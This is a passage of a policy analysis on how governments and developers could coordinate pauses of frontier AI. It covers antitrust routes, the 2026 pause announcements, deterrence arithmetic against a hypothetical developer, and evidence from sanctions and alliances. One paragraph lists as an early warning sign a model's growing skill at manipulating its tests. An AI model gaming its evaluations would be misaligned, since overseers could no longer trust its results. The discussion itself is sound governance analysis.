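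Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which they describe a plan and the department says whether it intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable letter would help, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. The process can take months, so the developers in the invented case should ask before anyone fails a test. The government can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

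Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the companies' meetings and find that a less restrictive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement to produce less would be a new use of this power, and the officials who oppose an exemption would have to approve it.

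Congress could settle the question by statute. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not released the final text as of early December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), so the Senate effort had not yet given developers any protection.

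A law requiring developers to stop would work better than one permitting them to agree to stop. Felstead explains that if a statute requires developers to halt when a model crosses a set threshold, obeying it is not a conspiracy. The statute would also bind companies that never wanted to cooperate. Without such a statute, developers could still agree now to test models jointly and warn one another of technical dangers, but they should leave the decision to stop a product to a government.

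### What developers have done so far

The pauses of 2026 did not need an exemption because the companies decided on them separately.

| Action | When | Did it depend on a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training after the Hugging Face break-in | August | No |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | September | No |
| Anthropic promises access for embedded evaluators | September | No |
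| OpenAI makes the same promise | September | It followed Anthropic's, but was not conditional on it |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November to at least January | No |
| Companies set common limits on development | Proposed in September | Yes, and they have not announced an agreement |

OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents with its own models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft before starting pretraining.

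The six-week delay set the company back somewhat, since Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It equals about a fifth of the seven-month lead over Chinese developers that Finke estimated. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work and was moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time, and Anthropic did not withdraw any product from sale. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes slow down without a promise from its rivals. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer would halt a profitable model for long enough to lose its competitive position.

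#### From company standards to legislation

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would get ongoing access to each company, similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek similar limits with authoritarian states. Holland & Knight describes how the second step might work, with a model that shows a particular ability, such as attacking software without human help, needing specified safety certificates before further development or release.

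Only the first of the three steps in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* has begun. In the article, Amodei argues that companies should set standards together while legislation is under way, because passing laws can take a long time. He also acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

The November essay gave more attention to legislation and proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before training, internal use and release, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. The law would also require embedded evaluators. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the last two principles as a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over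 its own improvement, and pacing at the frontier more generally. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, though this would depend largely on whether it set the limits itself or left the companies to negotiate them.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They called for flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News. OpenAI's proposal for perplexity thresholds, discussed earlier, dates from the same day. Both companies now want limits that also apply to their competitors, but they have proposed different measures.

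Anthropic has come closest to a conditional promise. In an essay on AI systems that build their successors, which Felstead quotes, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company was forecasting a pause rather than committing to one, and it did not specify what would start it. If all four developers in the invented case published the same sentence, each could wait for another to stop first. A regulator could end the wait by requiring all four to stop on the same date.

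## Getting members to carry out the response

Nobody can order ten governments to act together the way a regulator can order four developers to stop on the same date. After a finding, each government has to enforce the response in its own territory, and some may not. Developer A will consider this before it releases the model, so a response that members probably won't carry out deters less than its wording suggests.

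### Why a member might not act

The simplest reason a member might not carry out the response is its cost. In the earlier example, barring Developer A cost seven of the eight willing states $50 million each. It cost the eighth, which hosts the developer's largest foreign data centre, $450 million.

A government may also hope that the others will carry out the response without it. Suppose each of the eight values stopping the model at $1 billion. Each of the seven smaller states adds four percentage points to the chance that Developer A backs down, and the data-centre state adds 12. If all eight act, the chance rises by 40 points, which is worth $400 million to each. But each smaller state gains only $40 million from its own participation and loses $50 million, so it does better by leaving the response to the others.

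Ties to the developer can also weaken a member's response. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) observes that governments with conflicting interests often impose weak sanctions. In 1988 the United States wanted to force Manuel Noriega from power in Panama without permanently damaging the country's economy, so it introduced sanctions in steps and weakened them with exemptions. It finally used military force. A 1996 American law threatened foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but the government waived the sanctions for European firms, so Iran kept its access to Western money and technology. A member whose ministries run on Developer A's models would have similar reasons to grant exemptions.

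Finally, a government may say it doubts the evidence, either sincerely, since some alarms are false, or as an excuse not to act. Other members will struggle to tell which, so the agreement should require that government to take its objections to the appeal judges and carry out the response in the meantime.

### When the threat deters Developer A

Suppose the response stops all of Developer A's sales in the ten states for six months. Those states provide 60% of its $20 billion revenue, so it would lose 0.6 × $20 billion × 0.5 = $6 billion. Suppose also that breaking the safety condition gains it $4 billion in total, including the safety work it no longer pays for. If *p* is the probability that the members carry out the response, the threat deters when

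*p* × $6 billion > $4 billion

so *p* has to exceed two thirds. That is harder to achieve than it looks, because several steps have to succeed. If the chance of detecting a breach is 90%, the chance of a finding after that is 90%, and the chance that members then act is 80%, *p* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. A public release is almost certain to be detected, which raises *p* to 72%. The threat would therefore deter an open breach but not a hidden one.

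If the host state stays out, the other nine can take away only $3 billion. This is less than the $4 billion gain, so the threat cannot deter Developer A even if all nine are certain to act. But the host state doesn't have to be fully reliable. If the other nine are certain to act and the host state acts with probability *h*, the expected loss is 3 + 3*h* billion dollars, which exceeds $4 billion once *h* is above one third.

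The nine states could instead keep their ban in place for a year, which would put $6 billion at risk again and bring the threshold back to two thirds. But holding a group together for longer is hard. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the European Community banned imports from Argentina for a month in April 1982. Ireland and Italy dropped out when the ban came up for renewal in May.

### Wrongful penalties, reputation and being first

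This calculation assumes that only guilty developers suffer. Suppose an honest developer has a 10% chance of wrongly losing the same $6 billion. Honesty then costs it $600 million on average, and breaking the condition looks better by comparison. If *q* is the chance of a wrongful penalty, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from a breach, the threat deters when

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*

With *q* at 10%, *p* has to exceed about 77% instead of 67%.

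Wrongful penalties also discourage developers from joining. Let *V* be the value of membership, such as access to government contracts, and *C* the cost of meeting the safety conditions. An honest developer gains from joining only if *V* is greater than *C* + *qF*. If *C* is $500 million, *V* has to exceed $1.1 billion.

Doubling the penalty to $12 billion would lower the required *p* to about 43%, but it would raise the required *V* to $1.7 billion. A harsher penalty can therefore improve compliance among members but leave the agreement with fewer of them. Better detection raises *p* without making membership less attractive, and fewer false findings help with both compliance and membership. The parties should probably spend money on good evaluators before they increase the penalties.

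Reputation makes a breach easier to deter. If customers elsewhere would respond to a broken promise by withdrawing $1 billion of business, the net gain from a breach would fall to $3 billion. Leaving wrongful penalties aside, the ten states would then need a *p* of only one half. The nine states without the host could at best make Developer A indifferent between complying and breaching.

The value of being first may outweigh lost sales. A host state that expected the winner of the AI race to dominate everyone else would not care much about losing $6 billion, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate.

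### How often states have kept alliance promises

Military alliances provide two centuries of evidence on whether governments keep promises that have become burdensome. Studies in the 1980s found that allies joined their partners' wars only about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) took account of what each treaty required and found that states honoured 74.5% of their commitments between 1816 and 1945. An ally that had promised only to stay neutral, for example, kept its promise by staying out of the war.

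*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states had kept only 50% of their commitments, with a sharp difference between the periods before and after 1945. For defence pacts the figure was 41%, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Storm counts 59 tests of an alliance before 1945 and 43 afterwards, so 41% is 42 out of 102. Storm also gives a figure of 14% for defence pacts but doesn't state the period. Since 14% is six out of 43, it probably describes the years after 1945, which would leave 36 out of 59, or 61%, for the years before.

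The later figure is probably too pessimistic. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a defence promise as kept only if the ally joined the war and either sent at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. The United States is therefore counted as breaking its promise to Taiwan in 1958, although its navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships during the crisis. It is also counted as breaking two promises in 1969, when Honduras and El Salvador, both of which it had promised to defend, fought each other. The data cover only wars between states, so they leave out NATO's response to the attacks of September 2001.

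The newest estimate falls between the others. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), find that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by war. They also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure for these larger alliances.

These rates can be put into the calculation for Developer A, if detection and a finding are certain and there are no wrongful penalties.

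| Estimate | Promises kept | Developer A's expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 74.5% | $4.5 billion | Yes |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 67% | $4.0 billion | It is on the borderline |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 50% | $3.0 billion | No |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 41% | $2.5 billion | No |

The comparison is rough because going to war kills people, while barring a company costs sales. Governments may therefore find an AI promise easier to keep, though they may also find it easier to break quietly. Still, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so drafters can't assume a signed promise is enough.

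Researchers disagree about which states break their promises. Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), links violations to changes in a state's power or policymaking since it signed, and finds them more likely among major powers and non-democracies. A summary of later research by IGCC, a University of California institute, attributes reliability to the strategic situation and the opportunities to renege rather than to domestic institutions. Both accounts give reason to worry about the host state in the invented case, which may well be a major power and has an obvious opportunity to renege because it controls Developer A.

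Preparation may help members carry out the response. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports on a study of alliances from 1816 to 2000, in which states in alliances with a high level of peacetime military coordination were 23% less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than states in alliances with little. Close allies may coordinate more because they already trust each other, so coordination may not be the whole cause. Members of an AI agreement could still rehearse once a year with little effort, each drafting the order it would issue and checking that its officials could enforce it.

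### How often sanctions work

Even if every member acts, the target may refuse to change. Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 cases in which governments used or threatened economic sanctions between 1914 and 2000. They scored some cases more than once because the target or the goal differed, which gave 204 results. They rated both the policy outcome and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4, multiplied the two ratings, and counted 9 or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal was enough.

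By this standard, sanctions succeeded in 70 of the 204 results, or 34%. They succeeded 51% of the time when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30% of the time when the sender wanted regime change or another major policy change.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the previous edition of the study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five, or 4% of all the cases. In his view, force had settled 18 of the other claimed successes, eight lacked evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the study's co-authors, defended it, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from a Washington research institute, still puts the academic consensus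 at some meaningful change in about 40% of cases.

Much of the gap between 4% and 34% comes from what each side counts as a success. Hufbauer and colleagues give sanctions credit for helping, even alongside military force, while Pape gives them credit only when they work alone. Pape's standard suits an AI agreement that rules out force. But he studied governments, and he argues that nationalism makes people endure hardship rather than give in to foreigners. A company's shareholders have less reason to hold out. Pape also accepts that economic pressure can work in purely commercial disputes, and for Developer A the halt is partly a commercial matter.

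Companies are also easier to hurt than countries. The average cost to the target was 3.3% of national income in successful cases and 1.6% in failures, excluding Iraq, an extreme case. Developer A would lose $6 billion, or 30% of a year's revenue. Revenue is not the same as national income, but few countries have faced losses on that scale. The sanctions record becomes more relevant if the host state defends its developer, because the members then have to change a government's policy. If that government considers AI vital to its security, the success rate of about 30% for major goals is a better guide than the 51% for modest ones, and even 30% may be too optimistic.

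#### Whether joint sanctions do better

Research is divided on whether ten countries acting together achieve more than one acting alone. Hufbauer and colleagues rated international cooperation from 1 to 4 and found the same average, 2.1, in successes and failures. Successful cases had slightly less cooperation than failures when the goal was modest, and more when it was major. Recruiting a large group takes time and can weaken the measures. Governments may also not bother to recruit one when the target is likely to give in anyway, which would make cooperation look less useful than it is.

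Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the test with a newer dataset that also includes threats, and found that joint sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. The result depended on the number of issues at stake and on whether an international institution was involved. The theory is that a target facing several demands can split the group by satisfying some members, unless an institution holds the group together. After a finding, an AI council should therefore demand only that Developer A keep the model off the market until the evaluator confirms the fix. If one member adds a demand about taxes and another adds one about data centres, Developer A can bargain with each separately.

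Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines how a government gets others to join it. She found that governments cooperated more when the leading state accepted significant costs itself, which showed that it was serious, and when an international institution took part. In the Falklands case, Britain could bargain for support inside the European Community, where it had other business with the same governments. Under the AI agreement, the state that proposes a halt should therefore be among the first to give up something valuable.

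Outside help for the target matters too. In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues counted, another power assisted the target in 23% of the failures and 11% of the successes. The ban on helping Developer A replace its losses may therefore be as useful as another member's market ban.

### Threats that leave no sanction to count

All these success rates leave out cases where a developer expects the members to act and decides not to release its model, because the studies count only sanctions that were imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successes should happen before sanctions are imposed, because a target that would rather concede than endure them has every reason to concede early.

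Suppose the members of an agreement threaten 100 developers, and 60 back down. The members then penalise the other 40, of whom 10 give in. Counting only the developers who were penalised gives a success rate of 25%, but the agreement worked in 70 of the 100 cases.

Nooruddin (2002) jointly modeled whether a government imposes sanctions and whether they succeed, and found that the unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to work. This is statistical evidence that the sanctions governments impose are unusually hard cases. Severity also matters when sanctions are only threatened. Research cited in *Using the Carrot as the Stick* found threats far more effective when the threatened costs were severe.

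Alliances have the same problem, because an alliance that deters every attacker never appears in the data on whether allies keep their promises. According to Storm, war tested only 19% of the defence alliances in force after 1945, compared with 53% of earlier ones.

The bias can also run the other way, because governments often don't make threats they expect to fail, and those failures are missing from the record too. Nobody can correct for both biases with much confidence. Still, one defiant developer would not show that an AI agreement had failed, because the first developer to face the full response will be one that the threat did not deter. The secretariat should also record releases that developers postponed after a warning, allowing for some that would have been late anyway.

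### Making default harder

Members can reduce the chance of default by writing the response into national law in advance. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 lets the government put Security Council sanctions into force by order, without a new act of Parliament. An AI law could go further and ban the sale of a model automatically once the council makes a finding. A minister who wanted to protect Developer A would then have to suspend the ban publicly, instead of just declining to issue an order.

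A legislature can still go back on its country's commitment. In 1971 the US Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia, despite binding Security Council sanctions that the United States had voted for. An American court held that Congress could override the treaty obligation, and the imports continued until 1977.

Automatic national bans also help prevent governments from holding back in the hope that others will act, because every ban starts on the same day and no government can wait to see what its neighbours do. Hufbauer and colleagues favour quick, decisive sanctions, which give the target less time to adapt. The successful sanctions they studied lasted 4.4 years on average and the failed ones 8.4, partly because sanctions end when they succeed. The Falklands ban suggests that the measures should last until the council lifts them, instead of expiring unless members renew them. However,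 an automatic system applies a mistaken finding in every market at once, so it depends on a reliable technical review and appeal.

Compensation can make the agreement worth joining, but it doesn't remove the temptation to let others act. Without it, the data-centre state loses $450 million by acting and gains only $400 million even if everyone acts, so it is better off outside the agreement. The fund described earlier would reduce its loss to $275 million, which makes joining worthwhile. But acting would bring it only $120 million of additional benefit, less than the $275 million it would lose, so it would do better to stay in the agreement and let the others act. The smaller states have the same temptation, and it doesn't shrink if they owe their $25 million to the fund whether or not they act.

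A deposit can close that gap. Each state would pay money to an outside holder when it joined, and lose it if it failed to carry out the response. A smaller state, with a cost of $50 million and a gain of $40 million, would need to expect to lose more than $10 million by defaulting. The data-centre state would need to expect to lose more than $155 million. If members thought the holder would keep a defaulter's deposit only half the time, the deposits would have to be twice those amounts.

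Governments are reluctant to take one another's money, however. Under the euro area's budget rules of 1997, a country that persistently ran an excessive deficit could be required to lodge a deposit that might later become a fine. In 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany. In 2016, under revised rules, they set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. An AI agreement should collect money from members in advance and have them lose it automatically if a factual condition is met, such as having no national ban in place five days after the finding, so that ministers do not have to vote.

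Deposits may suit developers better than states. If Developer A had deposited $3 billion, the nine states and the deposit holder could together take $6 billion from it, as much as all ten states could without a deposit, because the holder would replace the host state's share of the threat. A fixed sum would keep small companies out, so the deposit should be a share of revenue, here 15%. It should also earn interest, or the developer will lose a lot of money by keeping its promise. This works only if Developer A joins, and a company planning to break the condition has a good reason not to join.

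Public reporting is the cheapest way to get members to carry out the response, and probably the weakest by itself. The secretariat would publish the date of each member's ban, the sales it had stopped and the exemptions it had granted. It should not rely on governments' descriptions of their own efforts. The reports also need protection from the states they embarrass. A UN panel of experts reported for years on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. In March 2024, after the panel had examined arms transfers between North Korea and Russia, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The AI secretariat's duty to report should therefore be permanent.

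If the ten states could agree on only two of these devices, they should choose automatic national bans and a deposit from the developer, because neither depends on a government being willing to act after the finding.

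## Developers and states outside the agreement

Automatic bans and deposits bind only those who join. The United States and China host most frontier developers, and neither has joined an agreement that would oblige it to halt a developer. Drafters therefore have to plan for the case where Developer A's host state never signs.

### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI in principle. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that AI cannot bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Common Dreams. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents national "AI sovereignty" as the alternative. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports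 that Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that AI's rapid progress "is not a reason to pause its further development", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

The administration's other reason is competition with China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

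Trump's position has softened a little since then. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). He wrongly added that China has none; it has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, though largely to control what they produce.

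The administration is more open to working with allies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg saw "potential benefits" in coordinating responses to some national security threats. Congress may also change course, since Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The president would still have to submit a treaty to the Senate, and two thirds of the senators present would have to approve it, so a domestic law is the more likely way to bind American developers.

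China's government favours international governance but has not offered to halt a model. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) describes plans for training places, application centres and closer alignment of technical standards, but no means of enforcement. In September the ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. The government had just published a new version of its AI safety framework, which contains recommendations.

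The Chinese government's main objection to a slowdown is that it could preserve the American lead. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September but also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same article, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's computing power, a question no government has answered.

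Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 19 November Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its chip rules again. AsiaOne reports that after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments now talk more about AI safety and have a channel for incidents, but neither has accepted a duty to stop a developer.

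In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries could agree on something narrower than a general slowdown. They would choose early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or a model's growing skill at manipulating its tests. When the signs appeared, specified development work would slow or pause before the dangerous capability arrived. Neither side would have to trust the other, but each would have to be able to detect cheating and penalize it. Methods for verifying what a rival's chips are doing are still immature, so the pact could begin with signs that inspectors can already check, such as unusual growth in the number of chips.

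### A coalition without the two leading states

Other states control things that frontier developers need, though their leverage over American and Chinese companies differs.

| What members control | Against an American developer | Against a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to their markets | Strong if it earns much of its revenue there | Weak if it earns mostly at home or gives its weights away |
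| Chipmaking equipment | Strong on paper, but the United States can retaliate | Mostly used up, because existing controls already withhold the best machines |
| Data centres | Can reduce its capacity, but it can move work home | Useful where it rents chips abroad |
| Evaluators | Can make testing a condition of sale | Can test published weights without permission |

Restricting market access is the easiest measure to use. If the nine states barred Developer A from their markets after a release, it would lose $6 billion a year. The failed model would earn $2.1 billion elsewhere, 70% of its $3 billion, so the company would be $3.9 billion worse off in the first year. This loss could change its decision to release the model, but if it did not, attackers abroad could still use the model.

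A large market can sometimes set rules that companies follow everywhere. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains that companies often apply European rules worldwide when making separate versions would be expensive. Market pressure works poorly for a rule about release, because a developer can switch a service off in one country and leave it on in another, as xAI did with Grok's image features. It should work better for a rule about training, since a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Members could refuse any model whose developer did not give evaluators access before training finished.

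Withholding chipmaking equipment looks like the strongest sanction, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML builds their light sources in San Diego, so the United States could stop production too. Against China, however, this sanction has largely been used already. The Dutch government licensed one machine for a Chinese customer in 2018, but under American pressure it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine, Reuters reported in January 2020. Bessent thinks Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they are still allowed to buy because they are developing their own, AsiaOne reports. He thinks they are many years behind. If they catch up, threats to withhold foreign chips will be much less effective.

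Data centres give smaller states some influence. The American rule of 16 November, which targets chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). A country that hosts data centres could forbid them to run a model that has failed its test, though it would rely on chips that the United States could stop supplying.

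Evaluators cost the least. President Macron told the General Assembly that countries must build the capacity to audit models instead of depending on "a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua. A shared team could test any published model and warn hospitals, insurers and other governments about it, including in countries that never joined. Testing an unreleased model would still need the developer's consent, which members can encourage by refusing market access to models their evaluators have not examined.

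These measures would do little about military use or a developer that keeps its model for its own research. They also would not sway a host state that considers the model vital to its security.

### Trade limits under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its Article 4 restricted trade with states that stayed out. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members either. Bans on imports of refrigerators and other products containing the chemicals also took effect in the early 1990s. A non-member could escape the restrictions if the members agreed that it was meeting the limits.

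The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members gave those countries less to gain from taking over production that members had banned. South Korea expanded its own production at first, then joined after seeing what exclusion from Western markets would cost, according to Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996). Taiwan could not join because of its disputed status, but complied anyway. Every UN member state is now a party, and no government ever challenged the trade limits before the WTO or its predecessor.

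The trade limits were only one reason states joined the Montreal Protocol. Companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals, and the United States, home of the largest producer, supported the treaty from the beginning. China and India joined only after richer states had agreed in 1990 to pay into a fund for poorer members. The Protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 states with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so outsiders faced a bloc that already dominated the market. An AI coalition without the United States and China would start with most of the market outside it.

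Drafters can still borrow that threshold. The agreement could delay trade measures until members account for, say, 25% of frontier developers' revenue, almost double the 13% at which Developer A's release stops being profitable in the first year. Early members would then not bear the cost of a ban that covers too little of the market to work.

The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because nobody could tell from a finished product whether the chemicals had been used to make it. An import ban on goods designed with the help of a forbidden AI model would fail for the same reason, so the AI agreement should restrict the AI service itself.

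### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how states can press outsiders without a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it now has about 40 members, including the United States and China. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix weak controls by certain dates and a "black list" of countries it considers a serious risk.

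Banks do most of the enforcing. When a country goes on the black list, FATF members must require their banks to examine business with it more closely, and may have to restrict that business. Even for grey-listed countries, many banks run extra checks or stop doing business there, because they could be fined heavily for a mistake. Losing access to foreign banks hurts the listed country's companies, and they press their government to reform.

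Studies disagree about how much money listed countries lose. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, covered 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used bank payment records and found that the number of payments a grey-listed country received fell by up to 10%, but the number it sent did not change. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows.

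The studies measure different flows in different countries, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The largest estimate deserves some caution, because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that deter investors. Researchers agree more that the lists affect laws. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed states criminalized terrorist financing sooner than others did.

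FATF's lists have mostly put pressure on states that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but through 2025 it did not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. FATF decides by consensus, so a large country with allies among the members is fairly safe from being listed. The lists also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, since a bank may find it cheaper to drop every charity in a listed country than to check each one.

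A coalition of middle-sized powers could list states that let developers ignore safety conditions, and require its members' cloud companies, insurers and banks to make extra checks before dealing with developers there. This probably would not change American or Chinese policy, but it could discourage small states from offering developers refuge, which is a more realistic aim for such a coalition.

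### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content. He tested this in a model with 15 regions, each of which joined only if membership left it better off.

Without a tariff, no stable club reduced emissions more than minimally, because each region preferred to let others pay. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50 a tonne, nearly full participation required a tariff of around 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff could not sustain full participation. A small penalty can therefore support a modest duty, but members may not be willing to impose the penalty needed for a more expensive one.

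Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), estimate that a climate club could achieve between 33% and 68% of the best possible worldwide cut in emissions, depending on its founding members.

A large economy can gain from imposing the climate club's tariff, since it collects revenue and foreign exporters may lower their prices, whereas barring Developer A deprives members of a useful product. A tariff also puts pressure on both the host state and the company. Suppose the host exports $400 billion of goods a year to the nine states. A 3% tariff would come to $12 billion. If the host's exporters bore half of that, they would lose $6 billion, as much as Developer A would lose from being barred.

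Nordhaus's results depend on outsiders not retaliating, and he wanted governments to change trade law to forbid retaliation. A coalition pressing the United States could not assume it would hold back. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies. A coalition that needs American chips would probably do better to bar the failed model and not penalize the host country's other exports.

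### What international law allows

A state outside the agreement does not break it by refusing to halt Developer A, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. Members can still respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, which lawyers call retorsion. For example, they can stop buying the developer's services for their own ministries if no procurement treaty prevents it.

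A countermeasure would normally be illegal, but the law excuses it because the target state broke the law first. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The state taking the measure must aim to end the violation and must not use force. Before acting, it must normally ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. The measure must also be proportionate to the injury.

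The Articles on State Responsibility clearly allow an injured state to take countermeasures, but they leave open whether other states may. Under Article 48, an uninjured state can demand an end to a violation if the duty breached protects a group's collective interest or is owed to the whole international community. Article 54 preserves that state's right to take "lawful measures" but does not settle whether these include countermeasures, because the International Law Commission found too little practice to decide. Governments still disagree. In 2019 Estonia argued that states could take countermeasures together to support a victim of a cyberattack, and France rejected the idea.

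For members, the agreement can avoid this dispute by listing the responses that each state accepts in advance. For outsiders, the best available duty comes from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. If criminals used Developer A's model to attack hospitals in one of the nine states, and the host state had ignored clear warnings, the attacked state might have a claim against the host. The other eight states would have weaker claims, as would all nine before any attack.

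#### Trade law's exceptions

A ban on an AI service could also violate the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services. How far a government must open its market depends on what it promised for each type of service. Governments must also generally treat similar services from all WTO members equally, so a ban on AI from outsiders alone would be open to legal challenge.

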